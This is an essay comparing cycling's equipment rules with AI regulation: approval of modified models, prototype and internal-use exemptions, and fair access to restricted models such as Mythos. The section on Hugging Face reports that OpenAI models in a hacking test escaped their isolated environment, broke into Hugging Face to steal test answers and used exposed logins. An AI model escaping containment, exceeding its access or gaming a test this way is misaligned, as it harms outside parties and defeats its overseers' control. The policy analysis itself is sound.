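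The number of agents is the hardest layer to record, because the risk can come from interactions between systems that have each passed their own assessment. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm levels on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those in its validation tests, and may work less well even though nobody has changed it. A group of AI agents passing work to one another could have the same problem, and the model may decide how many agents to start.

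A model can also become riskier when no layer has changed. People may find a new way past its safeguards, as Amazon researchers reportedly did with Fable 5. A regime that reviewed only modifications would miss this.

### A model approved in March

Suppose an authority approves a hosted model in March. In April the developer adds a safeguard that blocks more requests about pathogens. In May it gives the model web access. In June a customer fine-tunes a version on its own documents through the developer's service. Whether the model needs new approval after any of these changes depends on the approval rule.

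| Change | Rule 1: any change | Rule 2: listed kinds of change | Rule 3: measured gain in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: new safeguard | Yes | No, if the list exempts stricter safeguards | No |
| May: web access | Yes | Yes, if the list includes new tools | Only if the model does better with the web |
| June: customer's fine-tuning | Yes, for each customer | Depends on how the list treats fine-tuning | Probably not, even if it now refuses less |

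Requiring approval for any change comes closest to the UCI's ban. In April, it would make the model less safe, because users would spend another month with the weaker safeguard if the review took the 30 days that the American order of June allows. In June, it would require 500 applications, one for each customer's fine-tuned version. Carmakers also have to report every change, but most changes need only new paperwork.

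With a list, the April safeguard could go ahead without review, while the May update would have to wait for one. The developer would know in advance which changes would cause a delay. Schnurr recommends indicative lists of changes that do and do not count, and points to European guidance on medical devices, which combines examples of significant and minor software changes with a flowchart. But whoever writes a list must foresee the dangerous changes. A list written when models worked alone might omit an increase from one agent to a thousand. "New safeguard" is also a loose category, since a developer could replace a strict filter with a cheaper one and still call it a new safeguard.

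Measuring capability deals directly with what the authority fears, whatever caused it. But the developer has to test the model in order to learn whether it needs testing, and small gains are hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose the approved model solves 40 per cent of a set of 100 hacking tasks, and a gain of 5 percentage points requires fresh approval. If each version attempts 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is:

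√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.07

That is 7 percentage points, more than the gain the rule is meant to detect. Each version would need to attempt roughly 750 tasks for a 5-point difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level.

Whether an update crosses the threshold also depends on the baseline. If each update adds 4 points and the authority compares it only with the previous version, five updates can take the model from 40 to 60 per cent without any of them crossing the threshold. If the authority instead compared each version with the one approved in March, the second update would cross it, at 48 per cent.

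Capability tests have a more serious gap, because they measure what a model can do and often run with safeguards off. They would show no gain if a developer removed its pathogen filter, or if a customer's fine-tuning left the model just as able but more willing to help with an attack.

The most workable arrangement is probably a list of the kinds of change and what each requires, backed by measurement. The developer would report every change, as a carmaker does. Stricter safeguards could go live at once, and the authority could check them afterwards. New tools, further training by the developer and weaker safeguards would need tests comparing what the model can do, and what it is willing to do, with the approved version. The authority could approve the developer's fine-tuning service, including its limits on training data and its checks on the results, instead of each version customers make.

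### What current laws count as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act fully defines substantial modification for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models. It means a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count, even if the system keeps learning in use. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to draw the first assessment, since a broad one leaves fewer changes to reassess later.

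These rules do not apply yet. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives postponed deadlines of 2 December 2027 for systems classified by use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The rules also fit general-purpose AI badly, because a system with no single purpose has no original assessment to compare changes against.

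For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice comes closer to a list backed by measurement. Samwald and colleagues list further training, additional tools and more computing during use as examples of changes that may materially alter a model. A developer that signed the code would have to decide whether adding web access in May materially altered its model. If so, it would have to complete a full risk assessment before offering the feature, then send the AI Office an updated report within five business days of confirming it. The code also covers risks that grow without a modification, and can require a new assessment because of serious incidents or better testing methods.

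California leaves more to the company. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but does not define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. A large developer could therefore set a high threshold, though it would have to publish it and could not legally lie about following it.

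The June customer would probably have no duties in Europe as the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this high threshold will exclude most fine-tuning. Computing is a poor guide to danger here, because teaching a model to stop refusing takes much less computing than teaching it what it knows.

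The developer may remain responsible for the fine-tuned version because the customer in the example never holds the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. But if the customer used its version to rank job applicants, the customer would become the provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the purpose.

### When anyone can download the weights

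All of these rules depend on somebody controlling the model after release who can report a change, delay it or reverse it. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody has that control. Anyone with suitable computers can discard the filters, fine-tune away the refusals, connect tools and run as many copies as the hardware allows. People who have already downloaded the model can also ignore any later improvements to its safeguards.

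A ban on modification like the UCI's would also be incompatible with open models. A model counts as free and open-source under the AI Act only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and the European Commission interprets the right to modify as a right to alter the model freely. The licence may contain proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but these will not stop someone who intends to break the law. Developers of open models with systemic risk still have the full safety duties under the Act, but most people who alter those models do not, because their changes fall below the one-third threshold.

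California law treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification and copying. The original developer must therefore publish a transparency report. Someone who later uses a single rented computer to remove the model's safeguards would probably not have to, because the duty falls on those who use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model.

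An authority could still approve the decision to publish a model's weights. It would have to test the model as a hostile user might run it, with the safeguards off, good tools and many agents, after testers had tried to fine-tune it for harm. It would also need to allow a safety margin for tools not yet invented, because withdrawing the approval would not retrieve copies already downloaded. The authority could reasonably approve a model as a hosted service but refuse to approve the same model for download.

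Companies that host downloaded models for others control the instructions, safeguards and tools in their own service, so an authority could approve that service and recheck it after changes. The authority could also approve a specific weights file and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone altered the file, its fingerprint would change. A hospital using the model could then confirm that it had the approved version, though the fingerprint would not cover any tools or instructions the hospital added.

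These checks would help organisations that want to use an approved model. The UCI can enforce its ban because a rider who has filed the fork lugs still has to bring the bicycle to a race, where a commissaire may look at it. But someone who modifies a downloaded model to attack a company's computers never has to show it to an inspector.

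## Exceptions for prototypes and for models not yet released

Inspectors may also never see a model that its developer uses only internally. Most laws on frontier models apply at release or shortly before it, and by then a company may have used the model for months. Cycling regulates products at this stage by letting a team race on a prototype only if the UCI has authorised it.

### What a prototype authorisation permits

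Under Article 1.3.006 of the UCI regulations, a prototype is equipment that is still in development and not yet on sale. The UCI's Equipment Unit must authorise a prototype before anyone races with it, and will do so only if the equipment is in the final stage of development and will go on sale within 12 months of its first use in competition. The manufacturer can request one extension if it has good grounds. Once the authorisation expires, teams can race with the equipment only if it is on sale.

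Riders may not use a prototype in track events or record attempts. The UCI does not explain why, but the promise to put the prototype on sale within 12 months would do little to make those events fair. A manufacturer could keep that promise by putting its frame on sale eleven months after an hour record, and no rival could have used the frame in the meantime.

The Equipment Unit also pays "particular attention" to the safety of equipment that is not yet on sale. The UCI therefore treats a product's unfinished state as a reason for more scrutiny.

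The exception lets a team use equipment that is not yet on sale, but the team must still ask the UCI for permission. BikeRadar's *7 times the UCI banned cycling tech* describes what can happen to a team without permission. In 2024 the Nice Métropole team came to the Étoile de Bessèges, a French stage race, with Ekoi pedals that the UCI had not approved, and had to find other pedals and shoes an hour before the stage. At Paris–Roubaix in 2026, Visma–Lease a Bike could not use a tyre-pressure system made by Gravaa because it was not commercially available.

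A prototype frameset probably needs frameset approval as well. The UCI's guide states that any item subject to an approval procedure must be approved in advance, and Article 1.3.006 exempts prototypes only from the requirement of commercial availability. An unreleased frame would therefore have to fit the same boxes as any other and come with the same safety certificate. Manufacturers can accept this because by the final stage of development they have usually settled a frame's shape, even if not its price or delivery date.

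A frame at an earlier stage cannot be raced. But the UCI's equipment rules apply to events, so engineers can test the frame in a wind tunnel or have a rider train on it without anyone's permission.

### From a ban to a registered permission

The present exception for prototypes began as a relaxation of older UCI rules that banned them. By July 2021 the UCI regulations already required prior authorisation, which lasted 12 months and could be extended once. The UCI could annul the results, impose a fine of CHF 5,000 to 100,000, or do both, but neither penalty was mandatory. The regulations forbade equipment designed specially for a record, but they did not expressly ban prototypes from the track.

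The UCI regulations of February 2025 are stricter on both points. They exclude prototypes from track events and make the fine mandatory for any breach, in addition to any penalty the commissaires impose, such as loss of the result for racing on an unauthorised prototype.

These penalties only work if the UCI knows what equipment teams are using. In January 2023 it gave itself the power to require registration of equipment teams intend to race on, and it introduced new equipment rules for that year's Tour de France. Cycling Weekly's *Teams face big fines and disqualification* reported that every frameset in the race had to carry an RFID tag, a label read by radio, to help the UCI track frames during random checks. Unreleased products had to be in the final stage of development and go on sale within 12 months of the application. Under the regulations, the 12 months run from first use in competition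 instead, which gives manufacturers slightly longer.

Cycling Weekly also noticed that the UCI had set no maximum length for the extension and had not made clear whether riders and teams would face penalties a year later if the brand never launched the product. The current regulations still set no maximum. Under them, failing to sell the product is a breach, but by the time that happens the race is long over, and the UCI has little direct power over a manufacturer that does not need a licence. The requirement to sell is therefore harder to enforce than the requirement to ask for permission, which a commissaire can check before the start.

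From 1 January 2027, the UCI's list of Approval Protocols will include one for prototypes, covering all disciplines. Prototypes, like framesets, should then have their own document setting out what an applicant must do.

### A fork with a millimetre to spare

In June 2025 Jake Stewart won a stage of the Critérium du Dauphiné, a major French stage race, on an unreleased aerodynamic bike made by Factor. Its fork legs were unusually far apart. In the same week the UCI announced new limits on handlebar width, wheel depth and fork width, and Cyclingnews' *Has the UCI just banned Factor's new aero bike* raised the possibility that the bike had become illegal before anyone could buy it.

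The fork turned out to be legal. According to BikeRadar's *The UCI rule changes for 2026 you need to know about*, it apparently measured 114 mm, 1 mm under the limit. The UCI regulations of February 2025 already allowed no more than 115 mm between the "internal extremities" of a fork, so Factor may not have needed any foresight to make what BikeRadar called a "canny design choice". The 2026 wording in Swiss Cycling's rulebook keeps that figure and adds that the measurement applies to the inside of the fork. For road bikes, the method of measuring seems to have changed more than the number.

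The handlebar rule was a bigger change. Since January 2026, handlebars for road races must be at least 400 mm wide, with at least 280 mm between the brake levers. A team can fit a wider handlebar in an afternoon, whereas replacing a fork that breaks the rules may require new moulds for the whole front of the bike.

A prototype authorisation lets a team race with a product before it goes on sale, but does not guarantee that the product will still be legal by then. AI developers run a similar risk when they show a model to selected customers before releasing it. They also cannot design a model to meet a threshold that is classified, whereas Factor could work to a published one.

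World Athletics, the governing body for track and field, has a comparable rule for running shoes. In January 2020 it decided that a shoe had to be on sale for four months before an athlete could compete in it. It later made an exception for "development shoes", which a manufacturer intends to sell but wants its athletes to try first. Once the manufacturer has submitted the specification, athletes may wear the shoe in competition for up to 12 months, but not at the Olympic Games or the world championships.

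A similar rule for AI would keep a model on trial out of places where a failure would do the most harm, such as hospitals and power grids. The American order of June 2026 does nearly the opposite. Its trusted partners can include operators of critical infrastructure, because they need time to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers get the same model. Both approaches are reasonable, because a shoe on trial mainly threatens the fairness of a race, while a model on trial can also help protect the organisation trying it.

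### How developers use unreleased models

Developers run a new model long before releasing it. Researchers measure what it can do, and when it is deployed internally it may have access to the company's own systems. Outsiders may try it in supervised trials. Selected customers may then get a preview, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A preview is the stage most like racing on a prototype, because the product is nearly finished, the conditions are real and a wider release may follow.

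| Use before release | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Outside the Act until the model goes on the market | Covered only so far as it counts as internal use |
| Internal deployment | Unclear for the most capable models | Large developers must assess the risks and send summaries to the state |
| Supervised trials | Real-world tests are not exempt; high-risk systems need a plan and approval | Not a release if the outsider mainly develops or evaluates the model |
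| Preview for selected users | Covered if the model reaches the European market | Counts as a release |

The EU AI Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before that point.

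The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. For many high-risk systems, Article 60 of the Act sets a rule that closely resembles the UCI's prototype rule. For example, a company that wants to test applicant-ranking software on real job applicants must send a test plan to the national authority and get approval, though it may treat the plan as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The trial may last six months, and the company can extend it by six more if it explains why. The applicants must normally consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the software's decisions. General-purpose models have no equivalent procedure.

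The Act is less clear about internal deployment. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer could rely on the exemption, and the Commission on the statement about systemic risk. Even on the developer's reading, the exemption would be narrow, because a company whose model writes much of the code for its products would struggle to argue that this work is not essential to them.

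The EU's code of practice partly fills the gap. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at set points during development, but their full report is due only when the model is about to go on the market.

California deals with internal deployment more directly. In their published frameworks, large developers must cover the risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The state therefore gets some information about unreleased models, but developers do not have to wait for a reply before using them.

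The federal framework begins later, in the 30 days before trusted partners receive a model, so a company could use the same model internally for a year without offering it to the government.

### The models that broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own, and it reported fuller findings in August.

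OpenAI (2026) was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took them. They also got into four accounts on other services using publicly exposed login details. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the system carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

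OpenAI at first said the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Many readers would have taken the second to be its next product. On 28 July OpenAI said that it was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for release was involved. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

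An approval that applied only at release would not have covered this prototype, because it was not going to be released. Approving GPT-5.6 Sol would not have helped much either, because the approval would have covered the model as customers use it, with its safeguards on, and OpenAI had removed them for the test. The UCI would have barred a comparable bicycle from racing, since it authorises only prototypes that are due to go on sale. A ban is enough to keep a bicycle out of a race, but an AI model can act outside a test without being released.

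None of the reporting rules clearly covers the incident either. Under the EU AI Act, the duty to report serious incidents would depend on which model was responsible, since a research prototype that never goes on the market is probably outside the Act. California requires reports of a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. The state also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could dispute whether several of these conditions were met.

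A bill in Congress has a similar gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Lieu and Moran cited the breach as an example of the danger, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report incidents only if they occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the gap.

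A testing exemption is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour thousands of times, and a regulator does not need a report each time. The exemption should end when the behaviour affects somebody outside the test. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its losses were the same whether or not OpenAI regarded the activity as research.

One breach does not prove that the period before release is always the most dangerous. OpenAI designed this test to draw out the models' full hacking ability, and by late July its review had found nothing else as severe. Which period is most dangerous also depends on the kind of harm. Few outsiders can use a model to plan an attack before its release, so release greatly increases the risk of misuse. But the weights can be stolen, or the model can escape from a test, as soon as it exists, when it may have fewer safeguards than at any later stage.

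### Twelve months is too long for a model

The UCI's window suits the pace of bicycle manufacturing. After the last prototype, a company still has to order materials, build the frames and ship them to dealers, which can take most of a year. It may also want to fix faults that riders find in races.

Developers replace frontier models much faster. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in September, and by early December it had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, Sol's fifth successor would have appeared before a 12-month permission for Sol expired. A developer could therefore keep its best model under prototype rules until replacing it.

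AI developers also need a long window less. A developer can copy a finished model in hours, although it may need time to find enough computers to serve it. The other reasons for delay are mostly testing, safeguards and commercial timing. A window of one or two months, with an extension of fixed length, would be closer to the UCI's intention than copying its rule literally. The 30 days in the American order are already nearly half the interval between OpenAI's recent models.

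An AI regulator would also have difficulty establishing when the window starts. The UCI counts from the first use in competition, which spectators can see and officials record. The AI regulator would have to count from the first time staff used a model for real work, and only the developer would know that date unless it had to register the model.

The rule for what happens when the trial period ends would also need to change. When a prototype authorisation expires, the UCI wants the equipment on sale. It would make no sense to force a developer to release a model after a trial that went badly. When a trial ends, the developer should instead have to apply for approval, return the model to contained research or stop using it.

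### The argument over covering internal use

The case for covering internal use rests partly on the fact that a model, unlike a racing frame, can be valuable before it is released. A frame is worth little to a team until somebody races on it, so a manufacturer gains nothing by avoiding UCI approval indefinitely. A developer can use an unreleased model to write software, find security flaws or help design its successor. If approval applied only at release, a developer with a doubtful model might keep it internal and go on benefiting from it. The rule would then protect customers, but developers could use the most capable models without the regulator's oversight.

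This matters more if models speed up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate is uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, the gap between the models a company has and those the public knows about could grow quickly. A regulator that saw only released models would be preparing for the risks of older models.

Researchers have good reason to resist a rule that requires permission before they run a model. They cannot test a model without running it, so they could not give an authority test results before the first run. Requiring approval for every experiment would also discourage the work that finds dangerous behaviour. OpenAI learned from its test that its containment was weaker than it thought, though the test harmed Hugging Face.

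Developers also worry about secrecy. A competitor could use a file on an unreleased model to learn what is coming, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn what to steal. The UCI's list of approved frames has revealed new bicycles before their launch. A leak about a frontier model could do more harm than spoiling a company's marketing plans. But governments already handle some of this information. CAISI has tested unreleased models, and the Commission learns of large training runs before they finish. Confidential registration would therefore increase an existing risk.

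The workload may be the strongest practical objection. A company produces many versions of a model in training and discards most of them. If five developers each put one new version into internal use every month, reviewing them all would take 60 evaluations a year. CAISI had completed just over 40 in total by May 2026. With so many evaluations to do, reviewers would probably spend less time on each model, including the few that needed a thorough review.

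These objections count against requiring approval for every internal model, but they are weaker against a duty to disclose such models. A developer could register a model when staff began to use it for real work, or when it passed a set level of capability, and give an independent evaluator access to it. METR has already studied the risks from AI agents inside four large developers, so such access is possible, although it still depends on the companies' consent. Previews could require an authorisation limited to named users and a set period. The UCI's rule on onboard devices is a precedent, since it lets the UCI grant exceptions for particular events, riders or teams.

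Contained research could go ahead without approval of each model, but the containment needs checking. OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated" in the post where it explained how the models had got out. Before a dangerous test, an inspector could examine the environment, confirm which outside systems it could reach, and check that someone would be monitoring it over the weekend.

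## The duty to sell, and who gets access to a model

Article 1.3.006, the UCI rule that limits prototypes, requires racing equipment to be of a type "sold for use by anyone practising cycling as a sport" and defines what counts as selling it. The laws of Europe, China and the American states do not require developers of AI models to sell them, so developers may sell a model to everyone, keep it to themselves or choose their customers. In 2026 Anthropic chose the customers for its most capable model, and the US government then began influencing such choices.

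### From an order to a delivery

To count as commercially available under UCI rules, equipment must be offered through a "direct and publicly available order system", which the manufacturer, a distributor or a shop may run. A company that sells only to buyers it has picked does not meet this condition. The seller must confirm an order within 30 days and have the equipment ready for delivery within a further 90 days. It must also advertise the price, which may not make the equipment "de facto unavailable to the general public" or unreasonably exceed the market value of equipment of a similar standard.

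Suppose a team first races on a new wheel on 1 June 2026 under a prototype authorisation. The wheel must be on sale by 1 June 2027. A customer who orders it that day should have a confirmation by 1 July but may have to wait until 29 September for the wheel. By then the team could have had a head start of almost 16 months, including two Tours de France, or longer if the UCI had granted an extension.

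Olympic track cycling has a stricter timetable, because the UCI doesn't allow prototypes there. For the Paris Games, equipment had to be on sale by 1 January 2024, according to the UCI registration document quoted in BikeRadar's *Japan’s €126k Olympic track bike and the spiralling cost of equipment* (2024). A rival federation that ordered a frame on 1 January could have had it by 30 April at the latest, almost three months before the Games opened.

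Custom-made parts can also qualify. The UCI's guide defines "bespoke" equipment as a product that belongs to a brand and a model range and can be adapted to the buyer. A handlebar moulded to one rider's forearms presumably qualifies if anyone else can order one moulded to theirs.

The purpose of all these rules is to give competitors equal access. The UCI also lists "equal access to equipment" among the criteria for exceptions to its rule on onboard devices. In road cycling, the duty to sell is a small burden on manufacturers, since they sponsor teams in order to sell bicycles. It is a greater burden in track cycling, where some national federations and sports institutes develop their own bikes to win medals.

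### Bikes priced not to sell

A federation that must offer its best bike to rivals can still set a price none of them will pay. Before the Paris Games, BikeRadar obtained the UCI's list of nearly 800 approved items, with pre-tax prices.

| Item on the Paris 2024 list | Team | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-IZU TCM2 | Japan | €126,555 | Complete bike, without pedals |
| UKSI-BC1 | Great Britain | €64,350 | Frame, fork and seat post |
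| Factor pursuit bike | Australia | €55,091 | Frame, fork, seat post, base bar, wheels and small parts |
| Pardus Time10 | China | €45,010 | Frame, fork and seat post |
| Hope HB.T Paris | Great Britain | €29,188 | Frame, fork, seat post, stem and handlebar |
| Dolan DF4 | Not stated | €1,683 | Frame |

At the Tokyo Games three years earlier, the most expensive bike on the equivalent list cost €28,000. Germany's pursuit frame cost €10,607.55, according to BikeRadar's *Leaked UCI document reveals cost of cutting-edge Olympic track tech*.

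The UKSI-BC1 frame came from the UK Sports Institute, which prepares Britain's Olympic athletes. Cycling Weekly's *Uncovered* reported that the frame had been raced only once, when Will Tidball won the scratch race at the world championships on it, and that this race had allowed it to be registered for the Olympics. The institute offered it to the public at £55,000 plus tax, more than twice the price of the Hope frame that most of the British team was expected to ride. The institute's website warned consumers that they could not cancel an order.

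Yardbarker called the price of Australia's Factor bike, US$59,999 or A$97,979, a tactic for complying with the UCI's rule. The figure of $100,000 that also circulates is probably the Australian price, rounded. As Cyclingnews' *Track bikes and equipment to be 'price capped' from 2027* points out, a federation can also discourage buyers by making the buying process obscure, and the Cervélo and Felt track bikes did not appear on their makers' websites.

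A high price can be set in good faith, because a manufacturer that spends years on a frame and then builds a dozen has to recover its costs from very few buyers. BikeRadar accepts that argument up to a point. But a federation that wants medals gains nothing by selling its bike to a rival, so it has little reason to keep the price down even where it could. *UCI adopts new rules for cycling equipment from 2026*, in the German magazine TOUR, describes "fantasy prices" at which nobody buys.

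The UCI already had the power to object to the Japanese bike's price. BikeRadar quoted the two price tests in July 2024, so they were in force when the bike was listed at €126,555. The comparison with "equipment of a similar standard" is weak. If the only similar bikes belong to other national programmes and also cost tens of thousands of euros, each extravagant price helps to justify the next. Hardly any of these bikes are sold, so there is no real market value to compare them with. The penalty is also modest, since the maximum fine of CHF 100,000 was less than the price of one V-IZU TCM2 at 2024 exchange rates.

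In September 2025 the UCI approved price caps for track equipment at the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. From 1 January 2027, maximum prices will apply to framesets, forks, wheels, handlebars and their extensions, helmets and skinsuits. The UCI said the caps were meant to prevent "excessive cost barriers" and give riders from all nations fair access. It had not settled the amounts at the time of the announcement. By April 2026, GCN Tech's *The Greatest UCI Ban Ever!* (2026) had discussed the caps together with the new registration procedure for Los Angeles.

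A price cap is easier to check than the older tests, since anyone can compare two numbers. Cyclingnews notes that a high cap might change very little, while a low one could reduce manufacturers' profits and their spending on development. A low cap would also make the delivery deadlines matter more, because a federation that can no longer discourage buyers with a high price could still do so with a long wait. The UCI would have to enforce the 30- and 90-day deadlines to prevent that.

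### Counting cars instead of prices

Motor racing has often addressed the same problem by requiring a manufacturer to build a minimum number of cars before it can race the design. In 1969, the sports-car class Porsche wanted to enter with its 917 required 25 cars. Porsche first showed the inspectors a few finished cars and the parts for the rest. The inspectors refused to accept these, so in April Porsche lined up 25 assembled cars outside the factory. The Group B rally rules of the 1980s required 200 cars within a year. Peugeot built 200 road-going 205 Turbo 16s, which looked like the company's small family hatchback but had the engine behind the seats.

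Manufacturers built these cars mainly because the rules required them. Few motorists had any use for one, but a rival or a collector could buy one. An inspector can check a production minimum by counting cars, whereas a federation can satisfy the UCI's rule about offering a bike for sale with a web page and a price. However, a production minimum shuts out anyone who cannot afford to build 200 cars, while the UCI's rule lets a small workshop make each frame to order.

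Requiring a minimum number of copies would be meaningless for an AI model, because a developer can make another copy at almost no cost. The developer alone decides who gets access to a hosted model.

### Mythos and its approved users

Selling a fast wheel to more teams makes races fairer and harms nobody. But releasing a model that is very good at finding software flaws to more customers can help both a bank that wants to repair its systems and a criminal who wants to rob the bank, and the developer cannot always tell them apart.

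In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations. Through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, they could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The company later released Fable to the general public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes Fable as having the same underlying capabilities with more guardrails and filters. The public therefore got a more restricted version of the product than the approved users did. The cycling equivalent would be a manufacturer selling the same frame to everyone but adding a speed limiter for most buyers.

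Developers restricted access to models in this way before Mythos. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners first, so that people had time to study each version before the next. More recently, it has given vetted security researchers special access to GPT-5.5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describes the handling of Mythos as consolidating this practice.

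In the summer the government began helping to choose the early users, whom the June order calls "trusted partners". On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of them, at the government's request, and said it had told officials of their participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

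The government also decided who got Mythos back first. Bove reports that its export controls led Anthropic to shut the model off for everyone in June, and that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it again about a week before general access was restored.

### Who is left out

Foreign governments and companies have the clearest complaint. On 2 June, the day of the order, Anthropic announced it was widening access to Mythos, which RUSI reads as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. An ally's hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones and face the same attackers, so nationality is a poor way to decide who needs protection.

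RUSI expects such countries to look elsewhere. Some are paying for their own models. In Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Chile launched Latam-GPT in February. Others rely on models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. This is awkward for American security policy, because if a country turns to downloadable models when it can't rely on hosted ones, no developer can monitor how it uses them.

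Smaller firms are at a disadvantage because early access has commercial value as well as security benefits. A partner that may use a new model only to inspect its own systems becomes more secure. If it may also use the model to write software or analyse contracts, it gains a lead of several weeks over competitors that weren't offered access. The UCI wrote its duty to sell to address this kind of advantage, and the argument for it applies here almost unchanged. Small firms also need protection as much as large ones do, although they benefit indirectly when a large partner finds a flaw in software they both use and reports it to the maker.

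The public's complaint is mainly about secrecy. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that under unpublished rules an administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude its Democratic counterpart, without anyone finding out. It gives no evidence that this has happened. The example is still a fair test of the system, because a company that suspects favouritism cannot check in the way that a cyclist can try to order a rival's bike to see whether it is for sale.

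According to RUSI, some security researchers with access to a model say it is unclear what type of access they have, how much of the model they can see and how freely they may test it.

### The case for keeping a model restricted

Defenders need access to a model before attackers do, because fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. A model may find a flaw in an hour, but the software's maker then has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade thousands of customers to install it. An attacker with the same model needs only one customer who has not installed the fix.

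Attackers use models that are on general sale. RUSI cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which a group backed by the Chinese state automated most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group built its own software around a commercially available model, so public access to the model contributed to the attack.

The same case also shows the limits of restriction. The group did not need an exclusive model, and much of its success came from its tools and its operators' skill. RUSI adds that models with downloadable weights have come much closer to the best closed ones on hacking tests, although the closed ones still lead in the most difficult work. So a restriction helps only for a time, and it helps less as similar models become available elsewhere. Many organisations would also gain more from basic precautions, such as proper login checks and defences against phishing,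 than from access to a restricted model.

Staged access also lets a developer vet users, give experts a version with fewer safeguards, and watch how a few hundred organisations use the model before millions do. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration's motives, but accepts that the administration's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. RUSI accepts tiers of access in principle, but objects that nobody has published who sets them, on what criteria, or what an organisation can do if it is denied access.

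### What a fair version would need

For a model like Mythos, a duty to run restricted access fairly is more promising than a duty to sell, which would be the wrong rule. Several of the UCI's clauses would also work for restricted access to AI models.

The "publicly available order system" would become a public application process. A developer would state which organisations qualify, such as operators of hospitals, banks and power networks, and maintainers of widely used software. It would answer each application within a fixed time and give reasons for any refusal. Nationality might be one of the criteria, but the developer would have to say so. The criteria would also need to cover price, because a developer could accept applications from everyone but charge a fee that only the largest companies could pay, as the track federations did. Volunteers who maintain open-source software would probably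 need free access.

A developer can publish its criteria for access without naming the partners it chooses. A list of everyone with access to a powerful hacking model would help a thief find the one with the weakest security. The developer could publish the number of partners by sector and country immediately, and their names when the restricted period ends. A competitor who had been treated unfairly would get the names late, but publishing them could still embarrass those responsible.

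This approach has limits also seen in the UCI's price tests. An official who wants to favour certain companies can write criteria that only they meet, and a word like "trusted" is as open to argument as "unreasonably". Numerical criteria are safer where possible.

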